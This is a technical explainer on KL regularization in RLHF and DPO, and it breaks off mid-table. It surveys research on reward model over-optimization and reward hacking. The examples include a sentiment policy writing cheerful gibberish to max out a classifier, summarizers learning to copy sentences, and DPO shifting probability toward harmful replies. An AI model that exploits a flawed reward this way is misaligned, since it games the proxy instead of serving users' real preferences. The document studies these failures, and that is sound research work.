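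PPO computes advantages by comparing these totals with the predictions of the value function, a separate network that estimates how much reward is still to come at each point in the text. At the start of the response, a perfect value function would predict the average penalized reward, 1.45. C then has an advantage of 0.44, B of −0.45 and A of −1.29, so the update makes C more likely. At β = 1, the average is 1.00, and the advantages become −0.10 for C, about zero for B and 0.61 for A. The update then moves probability from C back to A, because the policy has already gone past the optimum for that β.

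In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used this set-up to train models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They did not discount later rewards, so the final score counted in full for every earlier token. They also gave the value function its own parameters, because its updates could otherwise damage the pretrained policy early in training. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size.

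### Choosing β or choosing a distance

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence and let β vary:

e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

Suppose the target is 10 nats, the current divergence is 15 nats and β is 0.1. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent to 0.102. If the divergence were 9 nats, the error would be −0.1 and β would fall by 1 per cent to 0.099. The clip limits each change in β to 2 per cent, so β takes about 35 updates to double even if the divergence stays far above the target.

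With the controller, the developer sets a target KL divergence, and the controller adjusts β to keep the policy near it. Ziegler and colleagues set the target at 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 nats for vividly descriptive ones, each 24 tokens long. For summaries they fixed β instead, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The controller makes runs comparable by bringing them to the same divergence, which a fixed β did not reliably do.

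Stiennon and colleagues fixed β at 0.05. Their reward model's scores are log-odds, so a summary that scores one point higher than another should win 73 per cent of comparisons. At β = 0.05, the tilted distribution would multiply the reference model's odds of producing the higher-scoring summary rather than the other by exp(20), or about 485 million. A training run of ordinary length is unlikely to get close to such an extreme policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a simpler task, in which an automatic classifier scored how positive a text was. They estimated the best possible reward at each KL divergence by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After 2 million training episodes, the policies' rewards were still well below this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. The outcome therefore depends on the length of the run as well as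 on β.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied the method to GPT-3 and a broad range of written instructions. Its main variant added a second safeguard, an ordinary next-token loss on pretraining text:

J(π) + γ E_pretrain[log π(z)]

Here z is a passage of pretraining text and γ is the weight of the new term. This term acts as a forward KL from the pretraining data, so the model keeps imitating that data while it learns from the reward. It was added because RLHF had lowered the model's scores on some public language benchmarks, and mixing in pretraining text restored the scores better than a larger β did. The KL penalty covers only responses to RLHF prompts, so it constrains the model's behavior on other text only indirectly.

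### Keeping text fluent

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep responses in the range where the reward model is accurate, and also to keep the policy's output varied, coherent and on topic. They asked labelers to judge only style, so they relied on the penalty for coherence and topic, which were part of the task's definition.

The evidence on coherence is the most direct. Without the penalty, the policy trained against the sentiment classifier wrote almost the same string of cheerful words after every prompt, including "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this gibberish 99.97 per cent positive on average. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, produced different gibberish with the same score. Such a bonus amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, so it keeps output varied but lacks the information about language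 that a reference model provides.

A rough calculation shows that a small β can prevent gibberish but hardly discourage fluent ways of exploiting the reward model. Suppose the reference gives each token in a 48-token string of nonsense a probability of one in 10,000. A policy that always writes that string has a KL of 442 nats from the reference, and at β = 0.05 the penalty is 22 points of reward. Now suppose the reward model overrates some fluent mannerism that appears in one in a thousand of the reference's replies. A policy that uses it in every reply but is otherwise unchanged has a KL of only 6.9 nats, and the penalty is 0.35 points.

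A coding error by Ziegler and colleagues showed that fluent text can still be bad. The error reversed the reward but left the model regularized towards natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished.

Their summarization models also remained fluent, but those trained on 60,000 human labels learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which the researchers had not wanted. They did so 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Labelers still preferred these summaries to the human-written ones for 96 per cent of the posts and 84 per cent of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward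 model had correctly learned the labelers' standard, but the standard was poor. A penalty for diverging from the reference model could do little to prevent copying, since copied sentences are natural text and the pretrained model already copied sometimes.

### Over-optimizing a learned reward

A reward model is a measurable proxy for what people want. Optimizing it usually improves responses at first, because its scores match people's preferences on most ordinary responses. As training continues, the policy increasingly produces responses that the reward model overrates. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

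Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human judges. They trained several policies against an early reward model, using different values of β, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with stronger optimization the labelers' preference for them fell even as the preference predicted by the reward model stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. One policy reached a KL of 250, although the task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. Their final reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 63 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for people.

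Human labels are too expensive to trace the whole curve many times. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Some runs used PPO, with a KL penalty only in experiments on the penalty's effect. Others used best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

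With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for fitted constants, these formulas describe the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

PPO: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

In both formulas, the first term describes the initial gain, which is proportional to √KL for best-of-n, and the second the loss that grows with distance. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for PPO. If the formulas hold that far out, the score returns to its starting level at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for PPO, whatever the values of a and b. Gao and colleagues note that the PPO formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

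They fitted the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000 (5.9 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (10 nats). Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked at a larger KL and reached a higher value. Training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped a reward model of any size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL. The proxy score kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to √KL, which matches the pattern Bai and colleagues reported.

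These curves also show the limits of KL as a common scale for comparing runs. The trends were clean within one optimization method, but PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the KL without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can matter a great deal. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the curves looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

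Simple noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for high noise, and the expected gold gain is the proxy gain times the gold reward's share of the total variance. If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, the expected gold gain is two thirds of the proxy gain. The expected gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues suggest that the gold score falls because the proxy is unreliable on unfamiliar responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

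The gold reward model stands in for human judgment, but it shares its architecture with the proxies and may share their mistakes. The experiment also leaves out errors in human judgment, such as the preference for copied sentences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The PPO formula fitted those results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL did about as well, so the exact form remains uncertain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* treats Gao and colleagues' study as its closest empirical precedent and notes that they found no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

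### A penalty compared with stopping early

Gao and colleagues also varied β, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Penalized and unpenalized runs at the same KL had the same gold score, within the precision of the experiment. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, and Gao and colleagues describe its effect on that score as equivalent to early stopping.

At any given KL, though, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores. This fits the earlier result that the tilted distribution has the highest reward for its KL, but that result concerns only the reward the trainer optimizes. Gold reward did not measurably improve, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened, and Gao and colleagues set β to zero in all their other experiments.

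Hubinger and colleagues left open whether stopping at a chosen KL is equivalent to training with a penalty. In this experiment, the two were equivalent in gold score, though two policies with equal scores and equal KL can still write quite different responses.

The penalty can still limit exploitation. A policy held near the reference has less opportunity to exploit the reward model than one that trains without limit, and early stopping only helps if the developer knows when to stop. But the experiment did not find that the penalty improved the trade-off between distance and true quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also limits the change from the sampling policy, which slows the drift from the initial policy even when β is zero. The researchers could not explain why this indirect restraint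 seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty.

Another approach is to retrain the reward model during the run. Ziegler and colleagues did this with new labels on the policy's latest responses, which seemed important for summarization but made no difference for the style tasks. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a run into k rounds with a new reward model for each would add b d log k to the final gold score. This estimate, which they did not test, assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that distances in √KL add across rounds.

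### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The calculation with noisy proxies assumed normally distributed errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined errors with heavier tails. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy beats the target while staying under the limit.

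The construction uses a policy that almost always copies the reference but very occasionally produces a response with an enormous error in its proxy reward. Suppose that under the reference the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in one response out of a hundred, compared with one in a million under the reference, raises its average proxy reward by about 20 at a KL of 0.08 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million in one response out of 100,000, the gain is still about 20, but the KL is only 0.00015 nats. The true quality of its output hardly changes, because nearly every response is what the reference would have written. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a KL of 200 nats.

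No positive β prevents this, because the normalizing constant Z is infinite for every such β, so the tilted distribution does not exist and J has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which proxy reward is unlimited but there is no true gain over the reference. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that measures lose their value once people optimize them. By contrast, they prove that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true value of the optimal policy grows without bound as β approaches zero.

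The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies with a high score exist, but not that PPO will find one. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL would more likely both grow during training, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the KL at a fixed value, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. In their informal model, a policy that has reached this value can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme. This increases the KL, but the policy can offset the increase by letting its other responses lose some of the quality they gained in training.

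Whether this matters in practice depends on how heavy the tails of real reward models' scores are. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the written texts were approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were light-tailed, but random tokens are a poor model of what a trained policy writes.

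Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. The best sequence they found had only a modest score and was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that used it one per cent of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain 0.026 points of reward. If rewards are roughly normal, a tilted distribution with the same KL would gain about five standard deviations.

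Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and two models are a small sample. The reassuring theorem about light-tailed errors also assumes that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does with imperfect rewards. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. The checkers used in RLVR usually give bounded rewards, though they can still accept wrong answers.

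## The same objective inside DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on human comparisons, without the reward model used in PPO-based RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same KL-regularized objective and its exact optimum, the tilted distribution. The formula for that distribution gives the best policy for a known reward. Solving this formula for the reward gives the reward under which a known policy would be the best one.

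### From a reward to a classification loss

Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

The log-ratio is easy to compute because it needs only the probabilities two models give to one response. Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. But Z is the same for all responses to a given prompt, so it cancels wherever only differences in reward between those responses matter.

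The standard model of human comparisons uses only such differences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

In the three-answer example, C beats A in 88 per cent of comparisons, and C beats B and B beats A in 73 per cent. This is the log-odds rule that RLHF normally uses to fit its reward model. Rafailov and colleagues inserted their expression for the reward, so that β log Z cancels. They then put the policy in training, π, in place of π* and chose it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. With y_w for the preferred response in a pair and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

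L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ) ]

The average is over the pairs in the dataset. This is the loss of an ordinary binary classifier that predicts which response won.

At β = 1, π* gives A a probability of 0.179 and C a probability of 0.529. Their log-ratios are ln(0.179/0.5) = −1.027 and ln(0.529/0.2) = 0.973. The difference is 2, which equals their reward gap, so π* predicts the correct win rate of 88 per cent. The partly trained policy, with 0.1 on A and 0.6 on C, has a difference of 2.71 and predicts 94 per cent. With enough comparisons, the DPO loss would push this policy towards π*.

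The quantity r̂(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] is the policy's implicit reward. For π* it is 1.027 below the true reward for every answer, so the difference cancels when two answers are compared. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every reward function can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt. The substitution can therefore represent any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can.

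The gradient shows how training proceeds:

∇L = −β E[ σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) × ( ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l) ) ]

Each step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The weight on each pair is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and small when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. When training starts, the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. At π*, C wins 88 per cent of its comparisons with A, and each of these makes C more likely relative to A with a weight of 0.12. A wins the other 12 per cent, which have the opposite effect with a weight of 0.88, so the updates cancel. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

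β now converts log-ratios into rewards. A win rate of 88 per cent always requires an implicit reward gap of 2. At β = 1 the log-ratios must differ by 2, and at β = 0.1 they must differ by 20, so a smaller β makes the same labels demand a larger departure from the reference.

In the original method, the reference model generates both responses and people label which one they prefer. If a developer uses a public dataset and lacks the model that generated it, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training a reference model on the preferred responses. The remaining training is supervised learning. In their experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or improved on PPO's response quality in summarization and single-turn dialogue.

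### What the equivalence assumes

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as optimizing the same objective as RLHF. The two methods both reach π* only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data covers the responses that matter, the network can represent π*, and training finds the minimum of the loss.

The Bradley–Terry model implies that preferences are consistent. If C beats B and B beats A 73 per cent of the time each, C must beat A 88 per cent of the time, and people can never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Real judgments can break both rules, which affects RLHF as well as DPO because a standard reward model makes the same assumption. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that the two objectives have the same optima even in more general cases than the Bradley–Terry model. Inconsistent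 preferences therefore weaken how well either method reflects what people want more than they weaken the equivalence of the two methods.

RLHF and DPO can produce different policies when the network is limited. Suppose a model cannot distinguish B from C and can only raise or lower both probabilities by the same factor. With the true rewards and β = 1, RLHF would give B and C a combined probability of 0.80. DPO would give them 0.73 if the dataset compared only A with B, and 0.88 if it compared only A with C. When no available policy fits every comparison, the DPO result depends on which comparisons the developer collected. RLHF has a similar problem if the reward model is too limited, but a separate reward model need not share the policy's limits.

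DPO's classification loss is easier to minimize than a reinforcement-learning objective, but getting closer to the minimum can make the model worse. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with DPO to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. At β = 0.05, the model's win rate was 55.8 per cent after one pass through the data, 50.3 per cent after two and 38.0 per cent after four. At β = 0.005, it was 14.7 per cent after one pass and 0.5 per cent after four. These results suggest that the problem is the limit on what a finite set of labels can determine, rather than incomplete optimization.

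### When one answer always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a pair in which one response always wins. The Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite reward gap. Regularization weakens as preferences become more certain, and in this extreme case the tilted distribution gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of β.

The problem also arises when preferences are less certain. If people prefer C to A 80 per cent of the time, five labels will still all favor C in about a third of cases. A single label always gives an observed win rate of 100 per cent. When all the labels on a pair agree, the DPO loss falls from 0.13 at an implicit reward gap of 2 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. With a larger β, the policy reaches a given gap with less movement from the reference, but the loss still has no minimum.

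RLHF uses the same labels, so its ideal reward gap is infinite too. In practice the reward model underfits the labels, partly because developers regularize it, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty can still limit their effect on the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model. Early stopping can replace some of that protection, and so can similarities between prompts, because a network rarely fits each pair independently.

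Their solution is identity preference optimization (IPO), which rewards a response with its probability of winning instead of the log-odds. The objective is the policy's average win rate against a fixed distribution of responses, minus β times the KL from the reference. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. The loss for a labeled pair, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives in an equivalent form, is

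L_IPO = E[ ( log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β) )² ]

The factor of a half comes from counting each pair in both orders. The target for the log-ratio gap is 1/β in one order and 0 in the other, so the squared loss is smallest halfway between, at 1/(2β). At β = 1, a response that always wins gets a log-ratio gap of 0.5, which multiplies its odds against the loser by 1.65. If the gap grows beyond 1/(2β), the loss rises and training reduces the gap.

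IPO's optimum is also a tilted distribution, but the tilt comes from win rates. In the three-answer example, the win rates against the reference are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.76. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.26, compared with 0.53 under DPO. The same β therefore restrains the policy much more in IPO than in DPO, so we learn little about which method is better by comparing them at equal β.

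### Responses missing from the data

The DPO loss only includes responses in the dataset. A developer might compare responses A, B and C but never see D, a nonsense answer with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model. Halving the probabilities π* gives to A, B and C and moving the other half to D preserves the ratios between A, B and C, so the DPO loss does not change. But the reverse KL from the reference rises from 0.32 to 6.4 nats. In PPO, about half the samples would be D, each with a penalty of about 13β.

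Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove this weakness formally in *The Importance of Online Data*. They assume that DPO's learned implicit rewards are accurate on average over the reference's responses. If the reference gives some response zero probability, a policy can meet this condition and still have infinite reverse KL, and therefore a score of minus infinity on J. The same holds for IPO. In their proof, small errors in the implicit rewards of two responses covered by the reference make the policy's probabilities for those responses sum to less than 1. The remaining probability goes to a third response that the reference never produces.

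For a real language model, the KL is more likely to be large than infinite. Song and colleagues also show that, in that case, if no policy makes any response more than K times as likely as the reference does, the shortfall in J is at most proportional to K times the square root of the reward error. To allow for D, K would have to be a million.

RLHF has a better guarantee than DPO because its penalty applies to the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the best policy for those scores has a KL of at most 2R/β from the reference. RLHF therefore only requires the reference to cover policies within that distance. The limit is loose for small β: with R = 1 and β = 0.05, it is 40 nats. The reward model can also be wrong about responses that people never compared. The penalty detects when the policy produces unusual text, but it doesn't measure whether the text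 is good.

Song and colleagues note that the claimed equivalence of DPO and RLHF often relies on the implicit reward being right for every possible response. Supervised learning can only guarantee accuracy on average over the data. The theorem about DPO shows that bad policies can fit the data, but not that training finds them, so the size of the drift has to be measured in experiments.

They measured it with HyPO, a hybrid method that keeps the DPO loss on labeled pairs but also samples unlabeled responses from the current policy and uses them to penalize the policy's reverse KL from the reference model. The models were again trained to summarize Reddit posts. At 1.4 billion parameters, the DPO model ended 44.9 nats from the reference, compared with 27.1 for the HyPO model. At 2.8 billion, the distances were 69.0 and 49.0 nats. HyPO also had higher win rates when GPT-4 judged the summaries,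 with 46.4 per cent compared with 42.2 for DPO at the smaller size, and 50.5 compared with 44.4 at the larger.

Unlike DPO, HyPO requires sampling, but it still needs no reward model or value function. It scored below earlier PPO results on the same task, so the missing KL term cannot be the only difference between DPO and PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalize better to new responses.

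### Preferred answers that lose probability

Because the DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one declines more. Several groups have observed this, and the objective sometimes requires it. For example, B beats A in 73 per cent of comparisons, but π* at β = 1 makes B slightly less likely than the reference does because C is better than both.

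A model can learn this even if C is not in the data. Suppose its parameters place the three answers on a single scale, so that whenever B gains log-odds over A, C gains the same amount over B. The model then learns a gap of 1 from comparisons of A and B alone and arrives exactly at π*, which gives C a probability of 0.529. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, 100 responses shared 16 features and the data covered only the first 50. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the preferred responses less likely and the best response, which was not in the data, more likely. In a second simulation, with no shared features, DPO also raised the average probability of the responses missing from the data, although nothing in the data showed whether they were good.

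Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found cases in which probability shifted to the opposite of the preferred answer. They call the general phenomenon likelihood displacement. In their simplest experiment, models answered in one word whether they agreed with a statement. The researchers first trained each model to give the preferred word, then applied DPO to a single prompt. The preferred word's probability fell in every setting, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Results were similar when they used IPO or skipped the first training stage.

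In their explanation, DPO moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors that represent the preferred and rejected tokens. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token. For example, suppose the vectors lie on a single scale of negation, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. Favoring "No" over "Never" moves the state down this scale, which lowers the score of "No", lowers the score of "Never" by twice as much, and raises the score of "Yes".

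For full responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity by adding up the model's internal vectors over each response. Their CHES score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum, and a high score predicts a large displacement. They then tried to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests through direct preference training, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful replies. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than adding an imitation loss on the preferred responses.

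A falling probability for preferred answers is therefore not a reliable sign of a problem on its own. A developer has to sample from the trained policy to see which answers have become more likely instead.

### A penalty that grows faster than KL

Huang and colleagues blame over-optimization in DPO partly on the KL penalty itself, which they consider too weak to reflect how little the data show about rare responses. Their alternative, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), adds a chi-squared divergence, half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference's responses. The change to the DPO loss takes one line. Wherever DPO has log z, with z = π(y)/π_ref(y), χPO has

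φ(z) = z + log z

χPO also clips the resulting reward gap. For large z the linear term dominates, so raising a response's probability far above the reference requires a much larger reward. With rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone.

At β = 0.5, the optimum under KL alone almost always produces the nonsense answer D because of its mistaken reward of 10. Under the combined penalty, D is about 16 times as likely as under the reference, but still appears only about once in 60,000 responses. The combined penalty would limit an excellent answer just as much if it were equally rare under the reference. Huang and colleagues accept this limitation. Their guarantee compares χPO with any chosen policy π, with an error that grows with √(K/n), where n is the number of comparisons and K is the average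 of π/π_ref over that policy's responses. K is 5 for a policy that always answers C and a million for one that always answers D. The guarantee for DPO instead depends on the worst-covered policy the network can represent.

In their summarization experiment, the two methods performed about equally well at DPO's usual settings. With β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 55.8, a gap within the margin of error. After four passes, χPO won 48.0 per cent and DPO 38.0. With β = 0.005, χPO stayed between 50 and 53 per cent, while DPO's win rate collapsed. The same β is a stronger restraint in χPO, so some of this gap comes from the stronger restraint, which DPO could match with a larger β. The results indicate that χPO tolerates poor settings and long training, at least for one small model, but they do not show that it performs better than DPO when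 both are well tuned.

### Losses without a reference

Other variants remove the reference altogether. Simple preference optimization (SimPO), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token:

L_SimPO = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ ) ]

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a target margin. Dividing by length stops long responses from scoring low merely because they contain more tokens. β remains as a scale factor but no longer limits how far the policy moves from a reference model.

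The effect is clearest when every answer has the same length and γ is zero, because SimPO then equals DPO with a uniform reference. At β = 1, its optimum in the three-answer example is 0.09 on A, 0.24 on B and 0.67 on C, whatever probabilities the original model gave them. As with an entropy bonus, nothing in the loss distinguishes fluent text from gibberish. The policy gives fluent text higher probability when training starts, but the loss does not preserve this.

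*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists the target margin γ as SimPO's form of regularization. But IPO's squared loss rises once the gap between the responses passes its target, whereas SimPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and a larger γ requires a wider gap. A SimPO policy stays near its starting point mainly because of the learning rate and the length of training.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), from Hong and colleagues in the same year, sums the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response and a loss that raises the odds of that response relative to the rejected one. The supervised term fills part of the reference model's role by keeping the policy close to the preferred responses, and it directly counteracts a fall in their probability. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) reduces preference losses to standard forms and puts SimPO and ORPO in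 one class and DPO and IPO in two others.

The main practical gain from dropping the reference is memory, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. A DPO trainer can get much of the same saving by computing the reference's log-probabilities once, before training, since the responses never change. The guide also warns that without a reference the model is freer to drift or collapse, and that SimPO can be less stable than DPO in aggressive training. *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) reports that SimPO alone sometimes made the model depart from the instructions in its prompt. The researchers therefore added a supervised loss, much as ORPO does.

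*ConfPO* (2025) summarizes earlier results in which SimPO clearly beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of open-ended chat. Many other variants, including IPO and ORPO, showed no consistent advantage over DPO. SimPO's lead suggests that good chat scores do not require an explicit reference model, at least in runs short enough to stay near the starting model. These benchmarks do not measure losses in the model's other abilities, where the lack of a reference model would be most likely to matter.

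### PPO-based RLHF and DPO side by side

| | PPO-based RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data come from | The current policy writes new responses, and a reward model trained on human comparisons scores them | A fixed dataset of labeled pairs, written by the reference or by other models |
| Where β enters | It multiplies the KL penalty, which the trainer subtracts from the reward | It multiplies the log-ratios inside the classification loss, turning them into implicit rewards |
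| Whether the trainer measures KL | Yes, by estimating it from the policy's own responses in each batch | No, because the loss uses log-ratios only for responses in the dataset; measuring reverse KL requires new samples |

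## Estimating the KL term and its gradient

PPO and GRPO, unlike DPO, have to estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses, because the exact value is a sum over every possible response. The divergence between two next-token distributions has only one term for each token in the vocabulary, so a trainer can compute it exactly at each point in a sampled response. The improved estimator of Amini and colleagues does this. Most training code does less computation and uses only the probabilities that the two models give to the sampled tokens.

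Training also needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and differentiating an accurate estimate of the divergence can give a useless gradient. As a result, some popular training programs apply a different penalty from the one in the objective, or none at all.

### The estimators k1, k2 and k3

In a 2020 blog post, John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, described three estimators that most later work uses. For a token sampled from the policy, let δ = π_ref(y_t | h_t) / π(y_t | h_t). Then

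k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½ (log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

k1 is the familiar log-ratio, which averages to the KL divergence but can be negative. k2 is never negative, but its average is slightly off. k3 adds δ − 1 to k1. The average of δ over the policy's tokens is 1, because it equals the sum of the reference's probabilities, so the extra term averages to zero. k3 therefore has the right average, is never negative, and usually varies less than k1.

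Suppose only two tokens are possible. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.193 nats. For the first and second tokens respectively, k1 is 0.470 and −0.916, k2 is 0.110 and 0.420, and k3 is 0.095 and 0.584. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, k1 and k3 average 0.193 and k2 averages 0.172. The standard deviation of a single estimate is 0.55 for k1 and 0.20 for k3.

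k3 loses this advantage when the two models are far apart. If the policy's probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, k3 is 493 on the rare occasions when the policy produces the second token. Its standard deviation is then 15.6, compared with 0.22 for k1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, reject the claim that k3 is strictly better for this reason, and note that its variance can even be infinite.

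### Placing the term in the reward or the loss

PPO-based RLHF puts the estimate in the reward as a fixed number. GRPO instead adds β times the estimate to the loss and differentiates it. The two placements give different gradients because an average over samples depends on the policy in two ways:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇log π(y_t | h_t)]

The gradient of the expected value of the KL estimator k has two terms. The first arises because k depends on the policy's probabilities, and the second because those probabilities also determine how often each token occurs. Differentiating k in the loss produces only the first term, and putting k in the reward produces only the second.

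In the two-token example, the trainable parameter is the policy's logit, the log-odds of the first token. The gradient of log π is then 0.2 for the first token and −0.8 for the second. The true gradient of the KL divergence is 0.8 × 0.470 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.916) × (−0.8) = 0.222. It is positive because raising the logit moves the policy further from the reference, so a correct penalty lowers the logit.

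| Estimator | Average value (true KL: 0.193) | Gradient if placed in the reward (true gradient: 0.222) | Gradient if placed in the loss (true gradient: 0.222) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.172 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
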